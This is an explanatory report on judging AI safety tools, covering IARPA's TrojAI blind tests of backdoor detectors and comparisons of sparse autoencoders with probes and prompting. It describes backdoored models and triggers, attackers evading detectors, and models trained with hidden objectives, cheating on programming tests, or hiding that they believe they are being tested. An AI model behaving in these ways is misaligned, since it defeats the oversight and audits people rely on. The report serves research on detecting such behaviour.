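The biggest difference from NASA's scale is that a safety tool can lose its readiness level without changing. A battery in space will face much the same conditions in ten years, but a detector built for this year's AI models may have to examine quite different ones next year. In TrojAI's tests, backdoor detectors repeatedly lost accuracy on new models. Under the machine-learning levels, a system returns to a lower level when its developers change it, but here the change is in the models that the tool examines. GAO's guide fits this case better because it treats a technology that has worked before as new again if its environment is different.

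A funder can deal with this by specifying models and a date for every level, for instance "level 6 on openly available models released before July 2026". When a new generation of models appears, the tool goes back to level 4 for those models until someone tests it on them. Retesting costs much less if the first grant pays for test software that others can run than if every test depends on the original researchers.

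A realistic setting for testing a safety tool also has to include opponents, unlike one for testing a battery for use in space. People who plant backdoors can study a detector, and a model may have learned during training to hide what a tool is looking for. HACMS is a good template for the test because its attackers knew the whole design, had a fixed period to work in and were paid by the funder. By this standard, the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested were below level 6 whatever their scores, because nobody had yet trained a model to beat them.

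Level 9 is especially hard to establish. If a battery fails on a mission, the crew or the ground station will notice. If a backdoor detector raises no alarms for two years, it may have examined only clean models, or it may have missed every backdoor. Users can find out by regularly mixing in models with backdoors they planted themselves. If the detector catches 45 of 50, its detection rate for backdoors of that kind is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 79 to 96 percent. The result is weak evidence about other kinds of backdoor, so the planted ones should vary and outsiders should supply some of them.

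HACMS is encouraging for verification tools because its builders protected the helicopter from its camera software without proving anything about the camera software itself. Engineers could use the same approach to limit which files, networks or machines an untrusted AI model can reach. ARIA, a British research funder, has used HACMS as a precedent for more ambitious work on verified AI. But seL4's developers acknowledge that their approach suits properties that can be enforced by isolating components, and that it helps less when safety depends on the behaviour of a large component. For example, whether a model's medical advice is sound depends on the model itself, and nobody has a specification of sound advice as precise as the rule that a drone must ignore unauthenticated commands.

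## TrojAI: a funder that ran blind tests of backdoor detectors

In HACMS, one red team attacked a few vehicles. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, took a more statistical approach in its TrojAI programme. It paid teams to write software that finds backdoors in AI models. Separate teams of testers trained thousands of models for the software to examine and kept many of them secret.

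A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the planted behaviour.

### What IARPA set out to buy

The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), issued with IARPA, called for software that takes a finished model and returns the probability that it has a backdoor. The intended user had bought or downloaded the model and could look at its internal numbers, but had never seen its training data. The software had to work without human help, without a trusted clean copy of the model for comparison, and without knowing which method the attacker had used.

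Applicants first submitted a concept paper with up to three technical pages, plus a page on the key people and a page on the budget. The U.S. Army Research Office asked them what the idea was, why it was new, which problems would be hard and whether they had any initial results. Only the highest-ranked applicants could send a full proposal. Funding for the second year depended on "satisfactory performance" and available money, but the announcement did not say how much the test scores would count.

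IARPA planned a two-year programme, extended it in 2022 and opened its last test rounds in late 2024. The programme's web page, *TrojAI*, lists four lead contractors: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. IARPA told applicants in its announcement that they would share code, hold weekly calls and move on to harder tests as a group, rather than compete with one another.

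### How the blind tests worked

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes 19,264 reference models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

The testers usually divided each round's models into three sets. In round 1, they released 1,000 image classifiers with the answers, so teams could build and train their detectors. They withheld 100 more as a test set, on which teams could try their software repeatedly, and another 100 as the holdout set.

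The holdout set was necessary because a team can learn about secret models from its scores alone. In later rounds, teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours. A team that keeps only the changes that raise its score will gradually fit its detector to the test set without seeing any of the models in it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran the submissions on its own computers. Each team packed its detector into a single file that could run unattended. According to *Submission*, NIST's instructions for teams, the detector ran without a network connection, and NIST suppressed its logs to prevent leaks about the secret models. The detector examined one model at a time, and if it gave no answer for a model, NIST recorded a 50 percent probability of a backdoor.

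The testers had considered sending the secret models to the teams, which would have been easier. They decided against it because people could then have studied the models by hand, and IARPA was paying for an automatic tool. This decision meant extra engineering work, because research code often needs its author nearby to fix it when it crashes. NIST therefore provided a separate server where teams could check that their software ran.

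IARPA also set a target before each round. The measure was cross-entropy, on which a perfect detector scores 0 and one that always answers 50 percent scores 0.693. To beat a round, a detector had to bring its score down to about 0.347, halfway between the two. It could do that by giving the right answer a probability of 71 percent every time. That is too weak a basis for declaring a model safe, but IARPA used the target to decide when to make the problem harder.

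### Why the main measure changed

Cross-entropy is a penalty averaged across models. If a detector gives the correct answer for a model a probability of p, the penalty for that model is −ln p. The penalty is small when the detector is right but climbs steeply when it is confidently wrong. At a p of 10 percent the penalty is 2.3, and at 0.1 percent it is 6.9.

Suppose three detectors each examine 100 models, half of which have backdoors. Two of the detectors, one bold and one cautious, misclassify the same ten models, five with backdoors and five without.

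| Detector | Probabilities it gives | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | ROC-AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 99.9 or 0.1 percent | 0.692 | 0.90 |
| Cautious | 90 or 10 percent | 0.325 | 0.90 |
| Guesser | Always 50 percent | 0.693 | 0.50 |

On cross-entropy, the bold detector does no better than the guesser, and the cautious one beats the round. Teams soon noticed this. Reese and colleagues write that they spent significant time adjusting their probabilities and learned to clip them, keeping them away from 0 and 100 percent. The measure also gave teams a reason to keep their detectors' answers near 50 percent, and a team could improve its score a great deal this way without finding any more backdoors.

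IARPA therefore made ROC-AUC the main measure. It depends only on how well a detector ranks models with backdoors above clean ones, so clipping no longer improves its score.

After the change, the score no longer measured whether a detector's probabilities were accurate, and someone deciding whether to use a model needs accurate probabilities. ROC-AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in use, since that depends on the probability threshold the user chooses for flagging a model. A funder who adopts ROC-AUC should ask the team to fix that threshold before the test, and should also report the detection rate and the false alarm rate at that threshold.

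### Fidelity, a score for removal tools

Later in the programme, IARPA also tested tools that try to remove a backdoor, since throwing away an expensive model is wasteful. Such a tool can fail by leaving the backdoor in place or by damaging the model. The testers combined both in a measure called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

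Attack success is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. Suppose a tool reduces attack success from 1.0 to 0.2 and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs from 0.90 to 0.81. The tool has cut attack success by 80 percent and kept 90 percent of the accuracy, so its Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Very different tools can get this score. A tool that removed the backdoor completely but cut the model's accuracy to 0.65 would score 0.72, as would one that preserved all the accuracy but let the attack succeed 28 percent of the time. A bank might discard the less accurate model, while an army might refuse to use the one whose backdoor an enemy could still trigger. Funders should therefore look at both parts of the score.

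Fidelity can also make a weak tool look effective. A clean model has no attack to remove, so the testers counted the first part of the formula as 1 for clean models. In the language-model removal round of October 2024, the best tool had an average Fidelity of about 0.52, and NIST's own example code scored 0.45. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors. A tool that returned every model unchanged would have scored 1 on the nine clean models and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.43, only about 0.09 below the best tool.

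The submission that reduced attack success the most, to about 0.41, left the models scoring 25 percent on a multiple-choice knowledge test, the same as guessing among four options. Its Fidelity score did reflect this loss of knowledge: it was 0.30, well below the score for leaving the models unchanged.

### Scores on models the teams had not seen

In round 1, five submissions from four teams met the target on the test set. NIST then ran all five on the holdout set. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that three met the target again, scoring 0.225, 0.233 and 0.281, and two missed it, scoring 0.399 and 0.414. NIST took this as a sign that the teams, as a group, had not overfitted the test set. A detector overfits when it learns peculiarities of particular models instead of general signs of a backdoor.

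With only 100 holdout models, the margins of error were between 0.08 and 0.13. The two best scores, both from the team IceTorch, were clearly better than the target. The other three submissions scored too close to the target to tell whether they had beaten it.

The table compares the best score by a single detector on the test set with the best on the holdout set for the next eight rounds. Lower scores are better, and the target was about 0.347.

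| Round | Task of the models | Best test score | Best holdout score | Target met on holdout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Classifying images | 0.324 | 0.383 | No |
| 3 | Classifying images | 0.299 | 0.293 | Yes |
| 4 | Classifying images | 0.322 | 0.318 | Yes |
| 5 | Judging sentiment in text | 0.252 | 0.241 | Yes |
| 6 | Judging sentiment in text | 0.255 | 0.296 | Yes |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 0.297 | 0.322 | Yes |
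| 8 | Answering questions | 0.307 | 0.399 | No |
| 9 | A mix of the text tasks | 0.326 | 0.391 | No |

In three of the eight rounds, a detector met the target on the test set but none met it on the holdout set. Even the holdout results are optimistic, because they come from whichever detector turned out best. In round 8, the detector that led on the test set scored 0.307 there and 0.436 on the holdout set, where lower is better. The winner's curse explains part of such drops in performance.

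Combining detectors sometimes made the problem worse. In round 2, one combination of 12 detectors scored 0.267 on the test set, better than any single detector, but 0.716 on the holdout set, slightly worse than always answering 50 percent.

Teams also overfitted their detectors to the models IARPA had released. In round 4, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's first submission did badly. Its next three did very well on the released models but poorly on both secret sets. Its fifth did worse than those three on the released models but better on the secret sets, and it beat the round. In a grant application that reported only results on the released models, the second, third and fourth detectors would have looked better than the fifth.

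To find out how specialised the detectors were, the testers ran submissions from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from the other two rounds. All three rounds concerned image classification, so this was a fairly easy test. One team's detectors did well on the round 3 models they were built for but poorly on those from rounds 2 and 4. Another team's round 4 detectors did well only on round 4. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's later submissions worked on a wider range of models than its earlier ones. Adapting detectors from images to text took much more work, even when the general technique stayed the same.

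NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". Applicants who cite their leaderboard position seldom have a reason to mention this warning.

### False alarms and larger models

Clean models caused false alarms throughout the programme. Some were badly trained and made consistent mistakes that looked like the effect of a backdoor. Others had learned a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural Trojans".

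An alarm on such a model counts as an error in the test but may still be useful. It is a false positive for someone checking whether an enemy has tampered with the model, while someone who wants a reliable model might welcome the warning. An applicant should say which of these users the tool is for, because a test has to score the same alarm differently for each.

The testers reduced the problem by making their models as accurate and as resistant to deceptive inputs as they reasonably could. They set aside models that failed their accuracy criteria. This was sensible for a study of backdoors, but it probably made the detectors look better than they would in practice, because not all the models people download from the internet will be so well made.

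The share of models with backdoors also affects how often a detector's alarms are correct. The 2019 announcement sketched some stages in which only 2 percent of models would have a backdoor, but about half the models in the finished collection had one. If a detector catches 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models, 90 percent of its alarms are correct when half the models have backdoors, but only about 16 percent are when 2 percent do.

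Detection also became harder as models grew. Weight analysis, one of two approaches the teams had converged on, looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is quick and worked very well on some small models. The International Computer Science Institute's version had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on small networks that detect malicious PDF files, but 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. In an experiment with the same data and the same kind of trigger, its accuracy fell as the models got larger. The institute's researchers advise caution about this result, because larger models also differ in design and give the detector more features to overfit.

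Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to find an input that would set off the backdoor. It needs far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially for the larger models in later rounds. Even so, in the October 2024 detection round, which used language models trained to follow instructions, every detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, so giving every model a 50 percent chance of having a backdoor would have scored better.

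### Backdoors that fire less reliably

A backdoor can be useful to an attacker even if it often fails. If it works one time in five and the attacker can try ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Most of the test models had backdoors that worked nearly every time, so the testers checked whether detectors would also find less reliable ones, using models that NIST had trained but left out of the official rounds.

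One check used the question-answering round of August 2023. The testers ran every submission they had received by March 2024 on a new set of models. Most backdoors in these models scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale of effectiveness from 0 to 1, whereas those in the official test models had to score above 0.75. ROC-AUC fell surprisingly little, by a median of less than 0.05.

The other check used a language-model round from April 2024. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes a secret test set of 12 models, half of them with backdoors. All 12 were versions of Llama 2, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. Detectors from four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. The testers then ran the same four detectors on 12 models in which every backdoor worked less than 95 percent of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance.

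Twelve models are too few to measure a detector's accuracy precisely. The perfect scores are very unlikely to be luck alone, since a detector that guessed would rank all six models with backdoors above all six clean ones only once in 924 attempts on average. But a detector that catches six backdoors out of six may still miss many others, as the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 54 to 100 percent.

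The poor scores are just as imprecise. On sets this small, a detector with no ability could easily score anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The testers had also picked these four detectors because of their perfect results, so some decline was likely. The new models may also have differed from the official ones in other ways. The reassuring result of the question-answering check is more reliable, because the testers ran all the submissions and the original test set had 240 models.

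The two results show that a detector can lose a perfect score after a change that many users would consider minor, though they don't show whether unreliable backdoors are harder to detect in language models generally. A funder who sees a score of 1.0 on 12 models has good reason to pay for a larger test before letting anyone depend on the detector.

### What the proposals could not have shown

IARPA could have foreseen some of this without running tests. In its 2019 announcement, it predicted false alarms from models with natural weaknesses and said that teams would probably need new solutions for each stage. But the applicants didn't know which teams would overfit, or that trigger inversion would hold up better than weight analysis as models grew, and reviewers could not have known this from three pages of technical content.

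The tests also showed where detectors worked better or worse, which a single score hides. In an image round from September 2022, the testers selected detectors that had done well overall. These detectors correctly judged 87 percent of models that sorted images into more than 15 categories, but only 76 percent of models with fewer categories. Across the programme, detectors' performance often depended more on the details of a model's training than on its general design. These patterns are tentative, since they sometimes differed between rounds. For one image round, the testers had roughly 300 models to study but estimated that about 900 million combinations of settings were possible.

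Funding several teams had benefits that a reviewer judging each proposal separately might have missed. In one analysis, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team. Several teams could also share the cost of the test models, which would have been hard to justify for one grant.

The tests left out large parts of the problem. The biggest models had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. IARPA did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, or agents, which act on their own with software tools. The original announcement mentioned audio, but the programme never covered it. The announcement also excluded work on new attacks designed to evade detection, although testers could use attacks published by others. Published defences often fail against attackers who know how they work.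 On the readiness scale adapted for safety tools, a good holdout score is therefore evidence for level 5 at most.

The programme also did not establish whether anyone would use the detectors. The final report has a section on commercial and government impact, but it names no organisation that relies on a TrojAI detector. Kristopher Reese, the programme manager, pointed to research when he spoke to SIGNAL Media, a defence technology magazine. He counted a little over 150 publications and said that TrojAI's data had become something of a standard in research on backdoor attacks. He cited work by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which had no part in the programme.

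The final report says that TrojAI achieved its core objectives, but also describes large language models as an unsolved "security crisis" that makes traditional detection methods obsolete. Both statements come from people who ran the programme or received money from it. TrojAI did not produce detectors that a government could rely on for current language models, but it did much better at finding out how far detectors could be trusted and at giving other researchers something to test on.

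### What a small foundation could copy

A foundation judging one promising detector needs far fewer than 19,264 models. The testers estimated that training a simple image model takes 5 to 10 hours on an A100, a chip widely used for AI. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, computing for 100 test models and 100 holdout models would cost $2,000 to $4,000. The larger expense would be an engineer to build the models and run the test. The engineer must not work for the applicant, but several foundations could share one.

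The number of test models should depend on the claim. If a detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.80 on 50 clean models and 50 with backdoors, the margin of error is about 0.09. With six of each, it is about 0.26, so the result is nearly useless for deciding on a second payment. Measuring false alarm rates takes more clean models than people tend to expect. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector flags fewer than 1 percent of clean models, a tester would need to run it on about 300 of them without a false alarm.

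NIST has already done some of the work. The testers trained 28,235 spare models in addition to the official ones, and NIST has made such models public. Their catalogue entry, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, warns that they "should not be considered high quality". Some are just extras, but others failed the criteria for accuracy or attack success. For a foundation, this is partly an advantage, because a detector that raises false alarms on poorly trained but clean models will probably do the same for its users, and the foundation can find that out early at little expense.

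However, public models are suitable only for a first check, because the applicant may have built the detector with them. NIST released the test and holdout models from round 1 soon after the round ended, so they can no longer serve as a blind test. The funder should base payment on results from new models.

The foundation should also limit the number of attempts. For example, it could allow three submissions on the test set and then run the team's chosen version once on the holdout set. The grant agreement can state the target for that final run and the baseline the detector has to beat. It should also state what a method that does nothing would score, which the Fidelity results show is easy to overlook.

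Finally, the foundation should ask for software that somebody else can retrain. From round 9, NIST required every detector to have a mode in which it adjusts itself to a new set of example models. Retrainable detectors can still stop working when other software changes. When the testers tried to run older detectors on the image models of September 2022, the detectors could not load them because a standard software library had changed. A few days of paid maintenance each year would add little to the cost of the grant, and without it the foundation may be unable to repeat the test when new models appear.

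## Sparse autoencoders: an interpretability tool compared with simpler methods

TrojAI included a blind test in its first round, whereas developers of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for looking inside language models, began with demonstrations. Anthropic published an influential demonstration in October 2023, and other researchers began publishing large comparisons with simpler methods about 15 months later.

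### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders address a problem with neurons, the basic units of a neural network. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers can't tell which one is present from the neuron's activation alone, which is the number the model computes for it on each piece of text. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons.

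A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find those patterns, which they call features. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a layer of 512 neurons and, in their main example, looked for 4,096 features. They ran text through the model and recorded the layer's activations as a list of 512 numbers, x. For each feature i, the autoencoder then computes a strength:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

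Here wᵢ is a list of 512 weights, and b and cᵢ are adjustments, all of which the autoencoder learns. The "max" turns negative values into zero, which means that the feature is off. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features that are on:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a feature's own pattern of activity across the 512 neurons. If only two features are on, with strengths of 3 and 1, the reconstruction x̂ is b plus three times the first pattern plus the second pattern. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over 8 billion recorded examples:

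Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error, which grows as the reconstruction gets further from the original. The second term adds up the strengths of all the features, so it penalises the autoencoder for using many of them. The researchers choose λ, which sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose the autoencoder can rebuild an activation either with an error of 1 and strengths that sum to 20, or with an error of 4 and strengths that sum to 8. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 3 and 4.8, so training favours the more accurate version. If λ is 0.5, the losses are 11 and 8, so training favours the sparser one.

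After training, people or a language model read the texts that activate each feature most strongly, then label the feature. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature makes sense to anyone or helps with any task. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measure of whether their autoencoder was working, but wrote that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory".

### Why the demonstrations attracted support

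Many of the features were much easier to describe than the neurons. If the method also worked on large models, researchers might be able to list everything a model represents and check the list for signs of deception. In a forum post about *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". A funder could easily take this to mean that more money and computing power were all that was still needed.

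In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude Sonnet, a commercial model, and found millions of features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its activation, the model described itself as the bridge. According to *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a forum discussion of the work, features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images.

AI safety funders had supported the method early. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which other researchers wrote at about the same time as Anthropic's paper, acknowledges support for its authors from the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the MATS training programme. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying how the autoencoders work its two main goals.

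The bridge demonstration was striking, though asking a model to talk about a bridge also works. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them usually left the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported this loss on a scale that made it look small. Someone replied that a common score compared the reconstruction with deleting the activations, which is a very easy baseline to beat. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, agreed that the problem was real but thought the tool could still be useful.

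### Google DeepMind's test against linear probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that use a jailbreak (text that tricks a model into breaking its rules). They reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step towards understanding models, the tools should already help with some practical task. Ideally the autoencoders would beat the baseline, but coming close to it in a different way would also be a good sign.

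The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The other method used only one or a few autoencoder features. Smith and colleagues expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar requests, because a probe with access to every activation could learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

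The team trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to find synonyms for the words in a dangerous question. The linear probe had a nearly perfect ROC-AUC of 0.999 on this test. Single features did worse. Groups of five or more features nearly matched the probe on familiar requests but lost more accuracy than the probe on unfamiliar ones, although the team had predicted that they would lose less.

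Smith and colleagues suspected that the original autoencoders had been trained on too little real conversation, so they trained them further on chat data. This helped, but not enough to match the probe. The autoencoders' one success was to reveal accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a request ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the final test, which may have helped the probe. They thought they could have found the differences in other ways with more time.

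A score of 0.999 leaves no room for improvement, so the test could show that autoencoders were worse than a probe or about as good, but not that they were better. Funders would learn more from a task on which the baseline often fails.

Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this experiment. It also took into account that other attempts to use autoencoders had failed, that the known flaws were accumulating, and that the few clear successes were on rather narrow tasks. The team still expected autoencoders to help with exploring mysterious behaviour in models.

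### Do they add anything to the tools people already have?

A tool that does worse than a baseline on average can still be worth having for the cases where it does better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling from a model's activations whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They simulated a researcher who tried five standard methods on validation data and used the best one on a separate test set. They then added autoencoder probes to the options and measured whether the test score improved.

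With plenty of good data, the researcher would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested more difficult conditions, where they expected autoencoders to have an advantage.

| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | One answer made up from 5 to 95 percent of examples | No average gain |
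| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain over a standard probe |
| Unfamiliar cases | Eight tasks with changes such as another language | Standard probe did better |

Kantamneni and colleagues chose the winning method on validation data, which protected them from the winner's curse but not from weak baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had wanted autoencoders to win, say that promising results "initially tricked" them several times, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they looked harder for a good simple method. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and Google DeepMind's, so the two aren't fully independent, but this one covers 113 tasks, which makes it much harder to blame the result on one badly chosen task.

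### Steering a model

The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration was an example of steering, which means changing what a model writes by changing its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four places in two small models, and tested how well each method got the model to work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The baselines included fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples, and telling the model in a prompt to include the concept.

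A language model gave each answer a separate score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low. An answer that scored 2 for the concept and for fluency but 0 for the instruction got 0 overall. This matters because a model that answers a question about taxes by talking about a bridge has been steered too hard to be useful.

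Prompting did best at steering, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or at detecting whether a text contained a concept. For detection, one of the best methods just subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Wu and colleagues also tested a method of their own, so they had some interest in the outcome, but prompting still beat it at steering.

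Autoencoders need no labelled examples, an advantage their defenders often cite over most of the methods that beat them. In *AxBench*, a language model wrote the examples for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 training examples for a concept cost less than one cent. Avoiding labels therefore saves little money when someone already knows which concept to look for, though it could still be valuable when nobody knows.

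### Control tests on random networks

Supporters had other evidence that autoencoders found real structure. In one common test, a language model describes a feature, then uses that description to try to predict which texts will activate the feature. If the predictions are good, the feature appears interpretable.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested this with a control. The researchers trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that the usual scores often looked similar to those for trained networks. This can happen because a random network still receives real text, so one of its features may respond to a particular word and be easy to describe, even though nothing in the network encodes the word's meaning. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something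 the model learned. The researchers recommend running such controls routinely.

Another control is to test autoencoders on artificial data whose true features are known. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. This shows that an autoencoder can miss most of the features in its data, but the figure shouldn't be applied directly to real models, which may differ from the artificial data.

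### The case for the defence

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks the probing experiments were a poor test of autoencoders. Marks argues that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a probe handle unfamiliar cases. In Marks's view, the experiments tested whether probes generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, and there was never a strong reason to expect that they would.

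Marks prefers to use autoencoders when nobody has the data to separate a wanted behaviour from an unwanted one. For instance, it may be hard to collect examples that distinguish a model telling people what it believes from one telling them what they already believe. Marks and colleagues had tested the approach on a simpler case, a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They used autoencoder features to remove the influence of gender without data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later proved effective too. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, but still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists. Another researcher doubted that these situations would be common, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

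The best-known evidence in favour of sparse autoencoders comes from an exercise Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to find it without being told what it was. Three succeeded, with sparse autoencoders among the methods available. This is closer to real use than a probing score, because the teams had to work out what to look for. But four teams are a small sample, and several methods were in use at once. Marks, who helped run the exercise, has said that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, was a good baseline.

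The benchmark *AuditBench* makes such exercises repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that autoencoders helped this agent little on any of their four groups of models. They did help with one model, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat access alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Features about AI governance had prompted it to ask about policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes, and two of them did not look inside the model. In another case, the autoencoder pointed fairly directly to a model's habit of cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

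*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is a reply to *AxBench*. Automatic labels for autoencoder features are often poor, so a method can fail because someone picked the wrong feature. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to choose and name the features, autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. This suggests that the original comparison underrated autoencoders. But the improved method needs labels, so it loses an advantage that defenders of autoencoders had claimed, and prompting did better than fine-tuning in *AxBench* anyway.

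### What researchers turned to next

Subhash Kantamneni, who had co-led the probing study, and Marks both worked at Anthropic on a newer tool for looking inside models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it works. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents with the tool also beat baselines at investigating a model trained to misbehave. Like the loss for sparse autoencoders, the training objective does not directly reward truth, so these tests are important. Anthropic ran them itself, but an outside team could now repeat them.

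Other researchers have gone back to studying individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata had helped study an image model in which one neuron responded to both cats and cars. It became a famous example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape common to both.

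Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Cammarata warns in the essay that the figure is preliminary and depends on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one function. If the argument is right, sparse autoencoders addressed a much smaller problem than people thought. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who worked on *AxBench*, considers the argument little more than a hunch.

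In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. A language model given a written description of a neuron could also predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate that neuron. This test was easy, though, because the comparison passages were random, and random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to.

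The result about weak activations does not hold consistently across other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons to stay within the same limit, and the largest had to keep 21.5 percent. The largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many.

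Anthropic's work examines what neurons add to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is more useful to a funder because it includes baselines. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models through neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

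Neurons are also an obvious baseline for sparse autoencoders, since they come with the model and need no extra training. Bricken and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 on a very small model, and the neurons did far worse. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave descriptions of a model's computation as sparse as those from autoencoders. A tool's advantage over its baseline can therefore shrink because the baseline has improved, even if the tool works as well as before.

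Large laboratories have moved towards practical tasks. Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would measure progress on specific problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar shift in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) attributes the shift mainly to a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and to worries that models' written reasoning will reveal less about them, so it isn't simply an admission that the older methods failed. Even Goodfire, which has published its own sparse autoencoders, used probes to build monitors meant to catch models cheating on their tasks (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026).

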